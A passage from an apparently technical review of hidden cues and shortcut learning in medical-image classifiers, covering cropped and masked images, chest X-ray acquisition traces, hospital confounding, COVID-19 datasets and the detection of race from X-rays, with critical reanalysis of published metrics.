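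The labels used in training may also not match their description, which counts melanoma as cancer. *Crop it, but not too much*, by Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag, used the ISIC-2018 images, which come from the same collection as DermaMNIST. Its figures imply about 1,110 melanomas, or 11% of the 10,015 images, so a category that includes all the melanomas can't be only 6.5% of the data.

The team also reran PathMNIST, a set of bowel-tissue images, with 9,366 images in each category. For three of the four corners, the InceptionV3 row of the results table reads: accuracy 81.3649, recall 81.3649, F1 100, precision 89.7251. Precision is the share of "positive" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that the network finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it must lie between them and can't be 100 here. The column labels appear to be in the wrong order. With precision at 81.36%,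 recall at 100% and F1 at 89.73%, the numbers fit together:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.813649\times 1}{0.813649+1}=0.897251$$

A classifier that always answers "positive" produces exactly this pattern. Its recall is 100% because it never labels a positive image "negative", and its accuracy and precision both equal the share of positives in the test set. That share was 81%, so the test set was not balanced, even if the training set was. The share is also strangely high, since only two of the nine tissue types count as cancer. As with DermaMNIST, someone may have mixed up the category numbers when reducing many labels to two.

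The "balanced" ISIC-2018 results have the same weakness. A dataset's share of positives, q, follows from a network's accuracy A, precision p and recall r:

$$q=\frac{1-A}{1+r/p-2r}$$

On whole ISIC-2018 images, DenseNet121 had an accuracy of 0.858, a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.856. These scores imply that about 38% of the images showed cancer, so always answering "no cancer" would be about 62% accurate. On the crops, the networks were 61% to 64% accurate and found at most 8% of the cancers. A table that is supposed to cover balanced BreastMNIST, an ultrasound dataset, repeats these ISIC-2018 numbers to the fourth decimal under different row names, so it provides no evidence about ultrasound.

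Class counts are available for two more datasets. Nunnari and colleagues report that 80.8% of the 900 ISIC-2016 images they used were moles and not melanomas. For BreakHis, *Breast Cancer Histopathology Image Classification and Localization using Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) lists 1,370 malignant images out of 1,995 at 40× magnification. (It gives 652 benign ones, but the totals only add up with 625.)

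| Crops | Accuracy | Majority-class rate |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC-2016, VGG16 | 80.2% | about 81% |
| BreakHis 40×, InceptionV3 | 68.0–69.1% | 68.7% |
| BreakHis 40×, VGG16 | 71.7–72.7% | 68.7% |
| BreakHis 40×, ResNet50 | 55.2–58.0% | 68.7% |
| BreakHis 40×, DenseNet121 | 54.7–56.4% | 68.7% |

VGG16's small lead on BreakHis may not mean much either. It classified nearly every crop as cancer, and its precision and recall imply that about 69% of its test images were malignant.

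### What is left of the cancer results

A network with low accuracy can still have some skill, which can be measured by averaging the share of positives and the share of negatives it recognises. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on this average. On the PathMNIST corner crops, VGG16 recognised about 97% of the positives and 18% to 21% of the negatives, an average of 58% or 59%. On the ISIC-2019 corner crops, ResNet50 averaged 57% or 58%, after reordering the reported columns so that they make sense. Okonoda and colleagues treat ISIC-2019 as largely free of bias because accuracy on its crops is close to 50%, but by this measure it carries about as much signal as their PathMNIST corners, where accuracy was over 80%.

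A few results are higher than a network would get by always predicting the most common class. InceptionV3 reached 90.07% accuracy on the centre crops of PathMNIST before balancing, about nine points above the majority-class rate. Accuracy on some BreakHis crops reached 88%, while the majority-class rates at the four magnifications are between 68% and 69%. On a third set of stained tissue images, of invasive ductal carcinoma of the breast, all networks scored at least 85% on crops and above 89% on whole images.

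However, all of these images show tissue, even in their corners. Pathologists stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Tumours often have crowded nuclei, so cancer can make a crop darker or bluer. A 20-by-20-pixel crop is too small for a pathologist to judge the tissue's structure, but large enough to estimate its average colour. Okonoda and colleagues acknowledge that the crops keep colours and textures that correlate with the labels, though they describe these as non-medical.

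Centre crops of medical images can also contain what the classifier is meant to identify. The lung CT images in NoduleMNIST are centred on the nodule, so VGG16 may be using the nodule itself when it scores 85.81% on centre crops, compared with 84.84% on whole images. In the skin datasets, the centre crop sometimes contains part of the lesion.

A network can also score well by recognising patients it has already seen. BreakHis has 7,909 images of only 82 patients, and the carcinoma set has 277,524 pieces cut from 162 slides. If researchers split such data image by image, pieces of one slide end up in both training and test sets. A network can then learn to associate the slide's shade of stain with its diagnosis. Even the official split of DermaMNIST has this fault. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports that 1,006 of the 7,470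 lesions in DermaMNIST, or 13.5%, appear in more than one part of the split.

In the balanced rerun of DermaMNIST, networks scored above 90% on crops in many cases. This is strong evidence of a hidden cue only if about half the test images were cancers. The test set may also have been uneven, as it clearly was in the balanced PathMNIST and ISIC-2018 experiments, and then a network that always gave the same answer would score just as well. In the BreakHis rerun, which had 405 images per category, most networks scored 70% to 80%, and the scores near 70% could have the same explanation.

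The evidence for a hidden cue in these cancer datasets is much weaker than the paper's headline claim, because the corner crops of the non-tissue images mostly show networks giving the same answer every time, and the tissue crops contain a real signal that may come partly from the disease. The older results on faces are more convincing because their categories were equal in size and some of the crops really were blank.

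### Chest X-rays without lungs

Other researchers remove the region where the disease should be and keep everything else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025) with 93,203 frontal chest X-rays from the public PadChest dataset. They looked at five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), partial collapse of a lung (atelectasis), air between the lung and the chest wall (pneumothorax), and fluid in that same space (effusion).

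The team used automatically generated outlines of the lungs to make four altered versions of the dataset. Two versions removed the lungs, one along the outline and the other with a rectangular box around them. The other two kept only the lungs or only the box. The team trained a separate set of DenseNet-121 networks on each altered version and on the intact dataset, then tested every network on all five. The study therefore has results both for networks trained on altered images and for networks only tested on them. It reports AUCs, which a network can't raise by giving every image the same answer.

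Networks trained and tested on the same kind of image did well on every version. AUCs for effusion were between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the whole box around the lungs blacked out. The lowest AUC for networks trained on images with the box blacked out was 0.74, for pneumonia. The box also covers the heart, so blacking it out leaves little more than the shoulders, the neck, the upper abdomen and the edges of the picture.

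As a baseline, the team trained simple models on only the patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. These models scored between 0.60 and 0.77. The baseline is useful because a network can probably infer all three facts from the edges of an X-ray, and sick patients differ from healthy ones in all three. The networks given images without lungs beat the baseline for every condition, so these facts don't fully account for their scores, at least in the form the simple models could use.

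In the test-only experiment, networks trained on complete X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs, for all five conditions. With only the exact lungs visible, AUCs for pneumonia, atelectasis and effusion were near or below 0.5. The race-detecting network of Gichoya and colleagues had also done better without the lungs, but pneumonia, unlike race, should be visible mainly in the lungs.

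Part of this gap may arise because some altered images were more unusual inputs for the network than others. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal representation of each complete X-ray with that of its altered version, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.90 when they removed the lungs along their outline and 0.76 when they kept only the lungs. They warn against reading much into this difference, since an image without lungs shares more pixels with the original. But it does suggest that lungs on a black background were the more unusual input.

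Enlarging the masks gave similar results. For most conditions, performance without the lungs dropped sharply only once the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above 0.5 until the mask covered the whole image.

The team then tested all the networks on complete X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a separate dataset. The table compares two of the five groups with the baseline.

| Condition | Baseline without images (PadChest) | Trained on complete images (ChestX-ray14) | Trained without the lung box (ChestX-ray14) |
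|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Effusion | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Networks trained without lungs were close to guessing on complete ChestX-ray14 images, as one would expect if they had learned quirks of PadChest. But they had never seen a complete X-ray in training, so the lungs could also have confused them. Networks trained only on the exact lungs did nearly as badly, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.60. A cleaner test of the networks trained without lungs would have used ChestX-ray14 images with the lungs removed.

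A radiology resident with five years' experience read 75 of the test images, three for each combination of condition and masking. The images with the lungs masked out contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images masked along the exact outline of the lungs, and one was an enlarged heart, which that mask leaves visible. This suggests that the networks were not relying on ordinary signs of disease. However, the test had only one reader and a small sample, which the team chose using the network's scores. The resident also had to name conditions, whereas an AUC only requires the easier task of ranking patients. The resident found even complete X-rays difficult to read without knowing how they were taken.

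### Disease outside the mask, and masks that give the answer away

A classifier that performs well without the lungs may be detecting effects of disease elsewhere in the image rather than using a shortcut. Removing only the lungs leaves an enlarged heart visible. Fluid from an effusion collects around the lung, where a mask that follows the lung exactly may miss it. A serious illness can also change how a patient holds their arms or whether they can stand, and a network could detect this from the edges of the image. Such cues would result from the disease, but they would be a poor basis for diagnosing it.

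The mask can carry information too, because a program that traces the lungs leaves their silhouette in the image. If an effusion hides the bottom of a lung, the program may trace a shorter lung. If the heart is enlarged, the silhouette has a wider gap in the middle. A network can measure these shapes equally well whether the mask hides the lungs or everything around them.

Sourget and colleagues used boxes partly to remove this shape information, but a box still shows the height, width and position of the lungs. Suppose that a disease makes the box 30 pixels shorter on average, and that the box's height varies between patients with a standard deviation of 60 pixels. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives d′ = 0.5, so a network could reach the corresponding AUC of 0.64 by measuring only the height of the black box.

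As a control, researchers could train a network on the silhouettes alone and see how much of the performance it reproduces, or they could black out an area of the same size and position in every image. The second option loses some of the image but leaves no lung outline to measure. Outlining programs may also fail more often on diseased lungs, which neither control would fix. The PadChest team dropped images whose outlines scored poorly on an automatic quality check, and this may have removed some of the sickest patients.

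The same team's experiment with eye photographs shows that a mask can be a strong cue. They used 1,345 photographs of the retina from the Chákṣu dataset to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the size of the disc with that of the pale cup at its centre. The networks' AUC was 0.68 on complete photographs, 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.58 without the disc, and 0.44 when a box covered the disc. Unlike the X-ray results, these are what one would hope to see from networks that rely on the right part of the image.

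The researchers then enlarged the masks for one group of patients, either the healthy ones or those with glaucoma, and left the other group's masks alone. For the network trained on discs alone, the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. The network had evidently learned to treat a large visible area as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size indicates the disease only in combination with cup size. A network can therefore use the right region of an image but the wrong feature within it, and a masking test would not detect the error.

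### Earlier studies of eyes, lungs and skin

Other masking studies have found more signal outside the expected region. Sourget and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Hemelings and colleagues detected glaucoma with good results in eye photographs with the optic disc removed. The network may not have relied on a shortcut, because glaucoma also thins the nerve fibres that run across the retina towards the disc. The smaller Chákṣu dataset may have had too few examples for a network to learn such signs.

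For COVID-19, Haynes and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers could still separate healthy from unhealthy chest X-rays when the lungs were masked out, especially classifiers not pretrained on a related task. Signs of disease outside the mask are a less plausible explanation for COVID-19 than for an enlarged heart. Erukude and colleagues also describe a study by Majeed and colleagues (2020), in which maps of the regions that most influenced the classifiers often highlighted areas outside the lungs, and sometimes text printed on the image or areas outside the body.

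Bissoto and colleagues (2019) removed the central 70% of each skin image, which probably removed the whole lesion in most cases, although a large lesion might have extended beyond the mask. According to Nunnari and colleagues, the network still reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 on complete images. The mask did not follow the lesion's outline, so its shape carried no information about the lesion.

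Nunnari and colleagues tried the reverse on ISIC-2018. They removed the outer 30% of each picture and trained new networks to separate melanomas from moles. The AUC barely fell, from 0.944 to 0.940. Blacking out all the skin around the lesion lowered it to 0.936, while cropping closely around the lesion but keeping the nearby skin raised it to 0.961.

The two results are compatible because the border of a skin image can predict the diagnosis fairly well when nothing else is available, yet add almost nothing once the lesion is visible. Nunnari and colleagues go further and conclude that a network with a full view of the lesion concentrates on it entirely. Retraining can't establish this, and their own maps of influential regions are evidence against it for moles. In pictures that the network correctly classified as moles, it responded most to healthy skin near the border.

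## Which hidden cues have been found in medical images?

Some of the signal outside the diseased part of an image comes from how hospital staff and machines produced the image. These acquisition cues are the best-documented hidden cues in medicine, and most examples come from chest X-rays.

### From the patient to the file

The first trace depends on how the patient stands or lies. A patient who can stand usually presses their chest against the detector while the beam enters through the back, which gives a posteroanterior (PA) image. If the patient is too ill for that, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed, slide the detector behind the patient's back and take an anteroposterior (AP) image from the front. The heart lies near the front of the chest, so a PA image gives a good idea of its size relative to the lungs and chest wall, according to *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis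 by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022). In an AP image, the heart is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. If the X-ray source is a distance D from the detector and the heart a distance h, the shadow is larger than the heart by a factor of

$$M=\frac{D}{D-h}$$

For a PA image, plausible distances are D = 180 cm from the X-ray source to the detector and h = 8 cm from the heart to the detector, which give a magnification M of 1.05. For a bedside image, D = 100 cm and h = 15 cm give 1.18, so the same heart looks about 12% wider. The collarbones, shoulder blades and arms also appear in different positions in the two images.

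Exposure affects the grain. X-ray photons arrive at random, so the count in a pixel that receives N photons on average varies by about √N, a relative noise of 1/√N. If 9% fewer photons reach the detector, the relative noise rises by 5%. In the idealised example of grain given earlier, a 5% difference was enough for an AUC of 0.83 from only 400 pixels. A lower dose and a larger patient both reduce the number of photons reaching the detector, so grain can carry information about the machine and the body. The voltage of the X-ray tube also affects contrast, because bone stands out less from soft tissue at high voltages.

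The detector adds some blur, and its pixels differ slightly in sensitivity even after calibration. The manufacturer's software then sharpens edges, suppresses noise and evens out contrast. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) attribute differences in contrast and sharpness between hospitals' images to the type and generation of equipment, its hardware, this processing, and the protocols technologists follow.

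Next comes windowing. A detector may record 4,096 grey levels or more, but an ordinary image file has 256. Software therefore picks a window of raw values with centre c and width w, and converts each raw value x to

$$v=255\cdot\frac{x-(c-w/2)}{w}$$

Pixel values below the window become 0 and those above it become 255. A narrower window raises contrast at all spatial frequencies and sets more pixels to 0 or 255. Two hospitals that use different windows would therefore produce files with different histograms (counts of how many pixels have each grey level), even from the same patient.

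Finally, preparing the files for a dataset can alter the images. Shrinking an image usually averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens the grain, and resizing a rectangular image to a square changes the patient's proportions. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block only approximately, with the least precision in the fine detail, which can leave faint edges between blocks. PNG compression changes no pixels, so the file format can itself leave a trace.

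### How a trace becomes tied to a diagnosis

A trace can't help a classifier if it is equally common in ill and healthy patients. Suppose a share a of the ill patients have it and a share b of the healthy ones. A classifier that looks only at the trace ranks a pair correctly when the ill patient has it and the healthy one doesn't, and it has to guess when both or neither have it. Its AUC is

$$a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\tfrac12+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

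If 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have a portable image, a model that only recognises portable images reaches an AUC of 0.70 without using any sign of disease.

Projection is also closely associated with a patient's condition and may reflect how severe the disease is, according to Yayan (2026) in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*. Portable AP images make up 60.5% of the frontal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, where many patients came through intensive care or the emergency department, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. A radiologist can usually recognise an AP image, so this cue is hidden only in the sense that nobody reading the image would count it as a sign of pneumonia. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* states that studies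 of COVID-19 classifiers invariably ignore the possibility that the program is only distinguishing AP from PA images.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Researchers can also create a link between a hidden cue and a disease by combining data from places with different rates of that disease. Zech and colleagues showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. A CNN correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

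About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at the NIH. Sorting the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

A drop like that could have other causes, such as different labelling at Indiana. Zech and colleagues therefore drew samples from Mount Sinai and the NIH that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. When it was ten times as common at one site, the network's score on new images from those two sites went up, but its score on the Indiana images did not. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary external validation because the researchers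 changed the link between hospital and disease and measured the effect on the scores.

Some of the information about the hospital was visible in the X-rays. *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias with Bias-regularized Learning* (2019) recounts that over 80% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a tag marking them as portable inpatient scans, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients and their X-rays had no such tag. It also recounts that many NIH images labelled with pneumothorax (air outside the lung) showed a chest tube used to treat it, and that a network trained on the NIH images relied heavily on the tube. Such a network would be least useful for untreated patients, who need it most.

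### COVID-19 datasets

Early in the pandemic, many researchers collected X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. In the formula above, this makes a = 1 and b = 0, so any trace of the source is enough for a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues summarise *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) as finding that networks trained on such data learned to identify the source. The networks also used the lead markers that technologists place on X-rays to show the patient's orientation.

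Markers are easy to crop out, but contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, including the diseased lung. Zhang and colleagues built networks, which they call shortcut detectives, to detect these two cues. They took 46,894 MIMIC-CXR images with no disease finding, split them at random into two halves, and altered the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only from contrast. They trained a second kind of detective on sharpness in the same way.

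Each detective then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. In the first test, it had to be unable to separate the two groups using the original images, because COVID-19 clouds the lungs and a detective that responded to this clouding would raise false alarms. All of them passed, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second test, the team altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's images, and the detectives separated the groups perfectly.

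On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness detective identified COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained on the disease. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The team says these three have no such shortcuts. It would be safer to say they have no strong ones, since a detective also scored 0.56 on the Henry Ford data that served as the clean reference.

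The team also trained two COVID-19 classifiers and tested them on the three other datasets:

| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same source | AUC on the three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

The COVIDx network's perfect score was a warning sign of hidden cues. But the two training sets differed in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effects of contrast and sharpness. Even if those two cues were independent, their AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81 would combine to only about 0.91 under the bell-curve model used earlier. The network therefore either measured contrast and sharpness better than the investigators did or also used other cues, such as markers.

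The detectives also showed a large difference between real X-rays and ones made by an image generator. The contrast detective's AUC was 0.05, which means it ranked the real and generated images in reverse order in 95% of pairs, and so separated them as well as an AUC of 0.95 would. Adding generated images to one category of a training set could therefore introduce a new hidden cue.

### Telling four chest X-ray datasets apart

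In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested how well networks could still identify an X-ray's source dataset after sensible precautions. They trained networks on 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four datasets: CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and the NIH's ChestX-ray14. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

They saved all the images as JPEG files with the same compression setting, resized them to the same dimensions, and rescaled their pixel values to the same average brightness and overall contrast. No patient was in both the training and the test set. For the main experiment, they cropped each image to a box around the lungs and blacked out the two top corners, where markers are most common. The table gives F1 scores for a ResNet50.

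| What the network received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Lung crop, 224×224 pixels | 99.3% |
| Lung crop, 64×64 pixels | 97.4% |
| Lung crop, 32×32 pixels | 93.7% |
| Lung crop, patches shuffled | 97.8% |
| Lung crop, all pixels shuffled | 62.5% |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 99.0% |
| Filled shapes of 14 body structures | 86.6% |
| Outlines of the same structures | 88.6% |

Shuffling every pixel leaves only the histogram. The rescaling should have removed differences in average brightness and overall contrast, so the 62.5% must come from finer features of the histogram. One such feature could be an excess of black or white pixels left by windowing. The gap between 62.5% and 97.8% shows how much more a network gets from patterns within small patches, such as texture.

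Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture are the main source of the bias and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second conflicts with the 88.6% achieved from outlines alone. Outlines may work because the lungs fill different shares of the picture in different datasets. Dack and Dai found that the left lung fills 16.8% of the picture on average in PadChest and 12.2% in CheXpert, with standard deviations of about 4 percentage points. That gives a d′ of 1.14, so this one measurement would separate the two datasets with an AUC of about 0.79.

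These differences in shape may come from the patients as well as the machines. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most PadChest patients in its sample were over 65, while patients aged 40 to 65 dominated CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. CheXpert also had a clear male majority. An automatic program drew the outlines, and it may make different mistakes on images that were processed differently.

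Saving all files in the same format doesn't remove the traces of earlier processing. Another group had already converted the PadChest copies, which were smaller than the other images, and two of the datasets were already JPEG files. Such fine traces probably explain little of the 93.7% at 32 by 32 pixels, because shrinking an image that far averages most of them away. However, some resizing programs compute each new pixel from only the four nearest original pixels, which would preserve much of the fine detail.

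Randomly changing noise, contrast and sharpness during training lowered the score for lung crops only to 98.3%. The result was the same at two settings for how often the changes occurred, so Dack and Dai conclude that frequency doesn't matter. But the supplement to *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* lists different rates only for added Gaussian noise, so the comparison is weak evidence about the frequency of the other changes.

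### Beer, beans and knees

Images from different hospitals or datasets can differ because they come from different machines, but what a patient eats or drinks should leave no mark on a knee X-ray. Hill and colleagues tested such labels in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024). Using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a large US study of arthritis, they trained ResNet18 networks to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

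They linked these results to other variables that a network can read from the images, including differences between clinical sites and equipment. Some of the signal probably came from the patients themselves. Men drink more beer on average and have larger knees, so a network that recognises a man's knee has some information about how much beer the patient drinks.

If a network can predict an attribute, that therefore doesn't show that the attribute has a physical sign in the body, because the network may be using something else that happens to vary with the attribute.

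### What could reveal race in a chest X-ray?

Gichoya and colleagues could not say which features their networks used to recognise patients' race, but their experiments restrict the possibilities. The signal survived high-pass filtering and lasted at outside hospitals. Blacking out any one ninth of the image made little difference. Networks trained on a single ninth did well with the top row and badly with the bottom centre. Each kind of cue should produce its own pattern of results:

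| Cue | After high-pass filtering | In single ninths | With any one ninth blacked out | At outside hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | Disappears: conflicts | Should be similar everywhere: fits poorly | Survives: fits | Fits only if hospitals share it |
| Overall contrast or sharpness | Survives: fits | Should be similar everywhere: fits poorly | Survives: fits | Fits only if hospitals share it |
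| Marker in one corner | Survives: fits | Should be in one ninth: conflicts | Fails for that ninth: conflicts | Fits only if hospitals share it |
| Projection and posture | Survives in edges: fits | Can be uneven: fits | Survives: fits | Fits if hospitals position patients alike |
| Shape of bones and soft tissue | Survives in edges: fits | Can be uneven: fits | Survives: fits | Fits |

The last two rows fit best, but that is weak evidence, because nearly anything that changes the shapes in the image would pass these tests, and so would a mixture of several cues.

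### Projection and other acquisition differences

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter made the main case that the way an x-ray is taken helps networks detect race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite his study for the finding that technical parameters such as view position are major reasons networks can do this. This could happen if patients of different races tend to arrive by different routes. For example, if more patients from one group come through the emergency department, more of them will have portable images.

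Differences in projection alone could produce an AUC of at most about 0.88 on MIMIC-CXR, where the networks scored between 0.94 and 0.98. About 20% of the patients with one of the three race labels are Black, and 60.5% of the frontal images are portable AP. If every Black patient had a portable image, the share among the others would be (0.605 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 51%, and the formula for a yes-or-no trace would give an AUC of 0.75. If no Black patient had a portable image, the AUC would be 0.88. The calculation is approximate because it mixes shares of patients with shares of images, but real differences in projection are surely much smaller than these extremes.

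Two other results suggest that projection isn't the whole explanation. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks trained on images from a single type of equipment still recognised race. Portable units, for example, take almost only AP images, so projection barely varies among them. Networks also recognised race in CT scans, which have no AP or PA view because the X-ray source circles the patient.

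Projection is one of many acquisition differences. Banerjee and colleagues list scanner settings, equipment models and technicians' preferences or biases as possible signals, but argue that these alone cannot fully explain the race signal because the networks worked in several hospitals. Their argument does not rule out habits common to American hospitals, such as how staff position larger patients or set the exposure for them. The evidence shows that acquisition influences the race signal, but not that it accounts for most of it.

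### Grey levels without structure

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether race can be predicted without anatomical information. They used 298,827 X-rays from three US academic centres and MIMIC-CXR. For each image, they counted the pixels at every grey level and converted the counts to percentages. They trained models on these percentages alone to distinguish Black patients from White patients, or from all other patients. The best neural network reached an AUC of 0.69, and gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, reached 0.77.

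This need not contradict Gichoya and colleagues, who got an AUC of 0.50 from average pixel thresholds for different tissues, because an average discards most of the information in a histogram. Four pixels with a value of 100 have the same average as two pixels of 50 and two of 150, but their histograms don't overlap. Differences in contrast or in the amount of black background can change the histogram without changing the average.

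d′ gives a rough estimate of how much the histogram contributes, because its square grows in proportion to the amount of independent evidence. The histogram's AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.06, and the full image's AUC of 0.98 to about 2.90. The ratio of the squares is 0.13, so the histogram holds about an eighth of the evidence that a network gets from the full image. This estimate is only a guide, since it assumes bell-shaped scores and compares studies with different patients, but it does show that the gap in evidence is much larger than the difference in AUC makes it look.

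Not all of that eighth could help with high-pass images, which keep differences in contrast but not in average brightness. A larger body, a lower exposure and a different window can all shift a histogram, so the histogram alone is not enough to identify the cause. This is presumably why Burns and colleagues also ran analyses within groups defined by body-mass index, scanner model, exposure and tube voltage.

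### Differences that software can put into words

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares two large sets of X-rays to find differences that can be described in ordinary language. The system takes 20 images from each set, and language models suggest how the two groups differ. Another model, trained on X-rays and text, then scores how well each suggestion separates the full sets. The system repeats this for several rounds and zooms in on promising regions.

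To apply RadDiff to race, the team first trained a vision transformer to predict race from X-rays, using 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients. It was about 75% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. They then used RadDiff to compare the White and Asian images that the model classified with more than 95% confidence.

The descriptions for White patients included catheter ports ending at a particular point near the heart, breathing tubes about 3.5 cm above the fork of the windpipe, large hiatal hernias and overinflated lungs. For Asian patients, seven of the top ten descriptions emphasised normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that the networks predict race largely from non-biological confounders.

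The RadDiff team's evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. RadDiff finds differences between groups of images, but the team did not test whether removing any of these differences made the classifier worse. Hernias and overinflated lungs are conditions of the body, and they could reflect an older group of patients, since the team did not balance this dataset by age. RadDiff is also unreliable on subtle differences. On the team's own benchmark, its top answer was right 47% of the time overall and 23% on the hardest pairs.

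The approach is also poorly suited to hidden cues, because it can only report what a radiology model can describe in words, so it would miss a 5% difference in grain. Gichoya and colleagues' networks still recognised race in images with no disease finding, where large effusions and collapsed lungs should be absent. RadDiff has identified some plausible contributors for White and Asian patients but has not measured the size of any contribution.

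### Bodies, and the conditions people live in

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) provides some direct evidence for the anatomical explanation. In it, a generative model alters an X-ray so that a classifier's score rises or falls, and experts describe what changed. For race, the changes involved the bones, the position of the collarbones and the upper lungs. The collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs as the classifier's score for Black patients rose.

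These structures are in the upper chest, which is consistent with the high scores for the top row of ninths. Bone edges also survive high-pass filtering. An anatomical difference would also be present in patients at other hospitals, and it could appear in CT scans and hand X-rays. Race is a social category, but groups of patients who identify with different races can still differ in average body proportions.

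However, the height of the collarbones in an X-ray depends on posture and the angle of the beam as well as on the skeleton. If a patient leans back or the machine points upwards, the collarbones appear higher. An apparent difference in anatomy may therefore be another effect of projection, and *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* includes a table of AP and PA images by race for this or a similar reason. The evidence shows that a classifier responds to the position of the collarbones, but not how much of the signal comes from them or why their position differs.

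Social conditions could explain several of these cues. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* says that the race signal is unexplained but may be related to differences in disease severity and general health between groups. The experts in the generative study considered chronic lung disease as a possible reason for enlarged lungs. They knew of no racial differences in lung volume as such, and pointed instead to behaviour, environment and unequal screening and diagnosis.

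The recorded diagnoses explain little, since the disease labels gave an AUC of at most 0.61. Gichoya and colleagues also expected the effects of disadvantage to build up with age, but found no such trend. That test would miss effects already present in childhood, and unequal care altogether. A patient who has trouble getting an appointment may first see a doctor in an emergency department, and so have a portable image at any age.

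Social conditions may cause differences in both image acquisition and the body, so the shares of the signal attributed to each explanation can't simply be added up. A sharper experiment would match patients of different races by projection, machine, exposure, processing, age and body size, retrain the networks on the matched images, and repeat the high-pass filtering. If the AUC fell close to 0.5, acquisition and body size would explain most of the signal. If it stayed near 0.95, anatomy or unrecorded differences in health would become much more likely explanations.

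## Does a diagnostic model use the hidden cues it carries?

A network trained to recognise race can do so from a chest X-ray, and a network trained to detect pneumonia receives the same X-ray. It is tempting to conclude that the pneumonia network exploits race as well. That conclusion rests on three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The image contains the attribute. Researchers can show this by training a new network to predict the attribute and testing it on new patients.
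- The diagnostic model encodes the attribute, meaning that its internal features hold information about it. Researchers can show this by leaving the model as it is and looking for the attribute in its features.
- The model's output depends on the attribute. To show this, researchers have to change the information in the model, or its link with the disease, and see whether the diagnoses change.

The race-detecting networks established that medical images contain information about race. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia experiment is a good example of how to test whether a diagnostic model uses such information, because they varied how strongly the hospital predicted the disease and the network's scores changed in response. Evidence that diagnostic models depend on race, sex or age is harder to obtain, because researchers can't change one of these traits in a patient and repeat the X-ray.

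### The frozen-feature test

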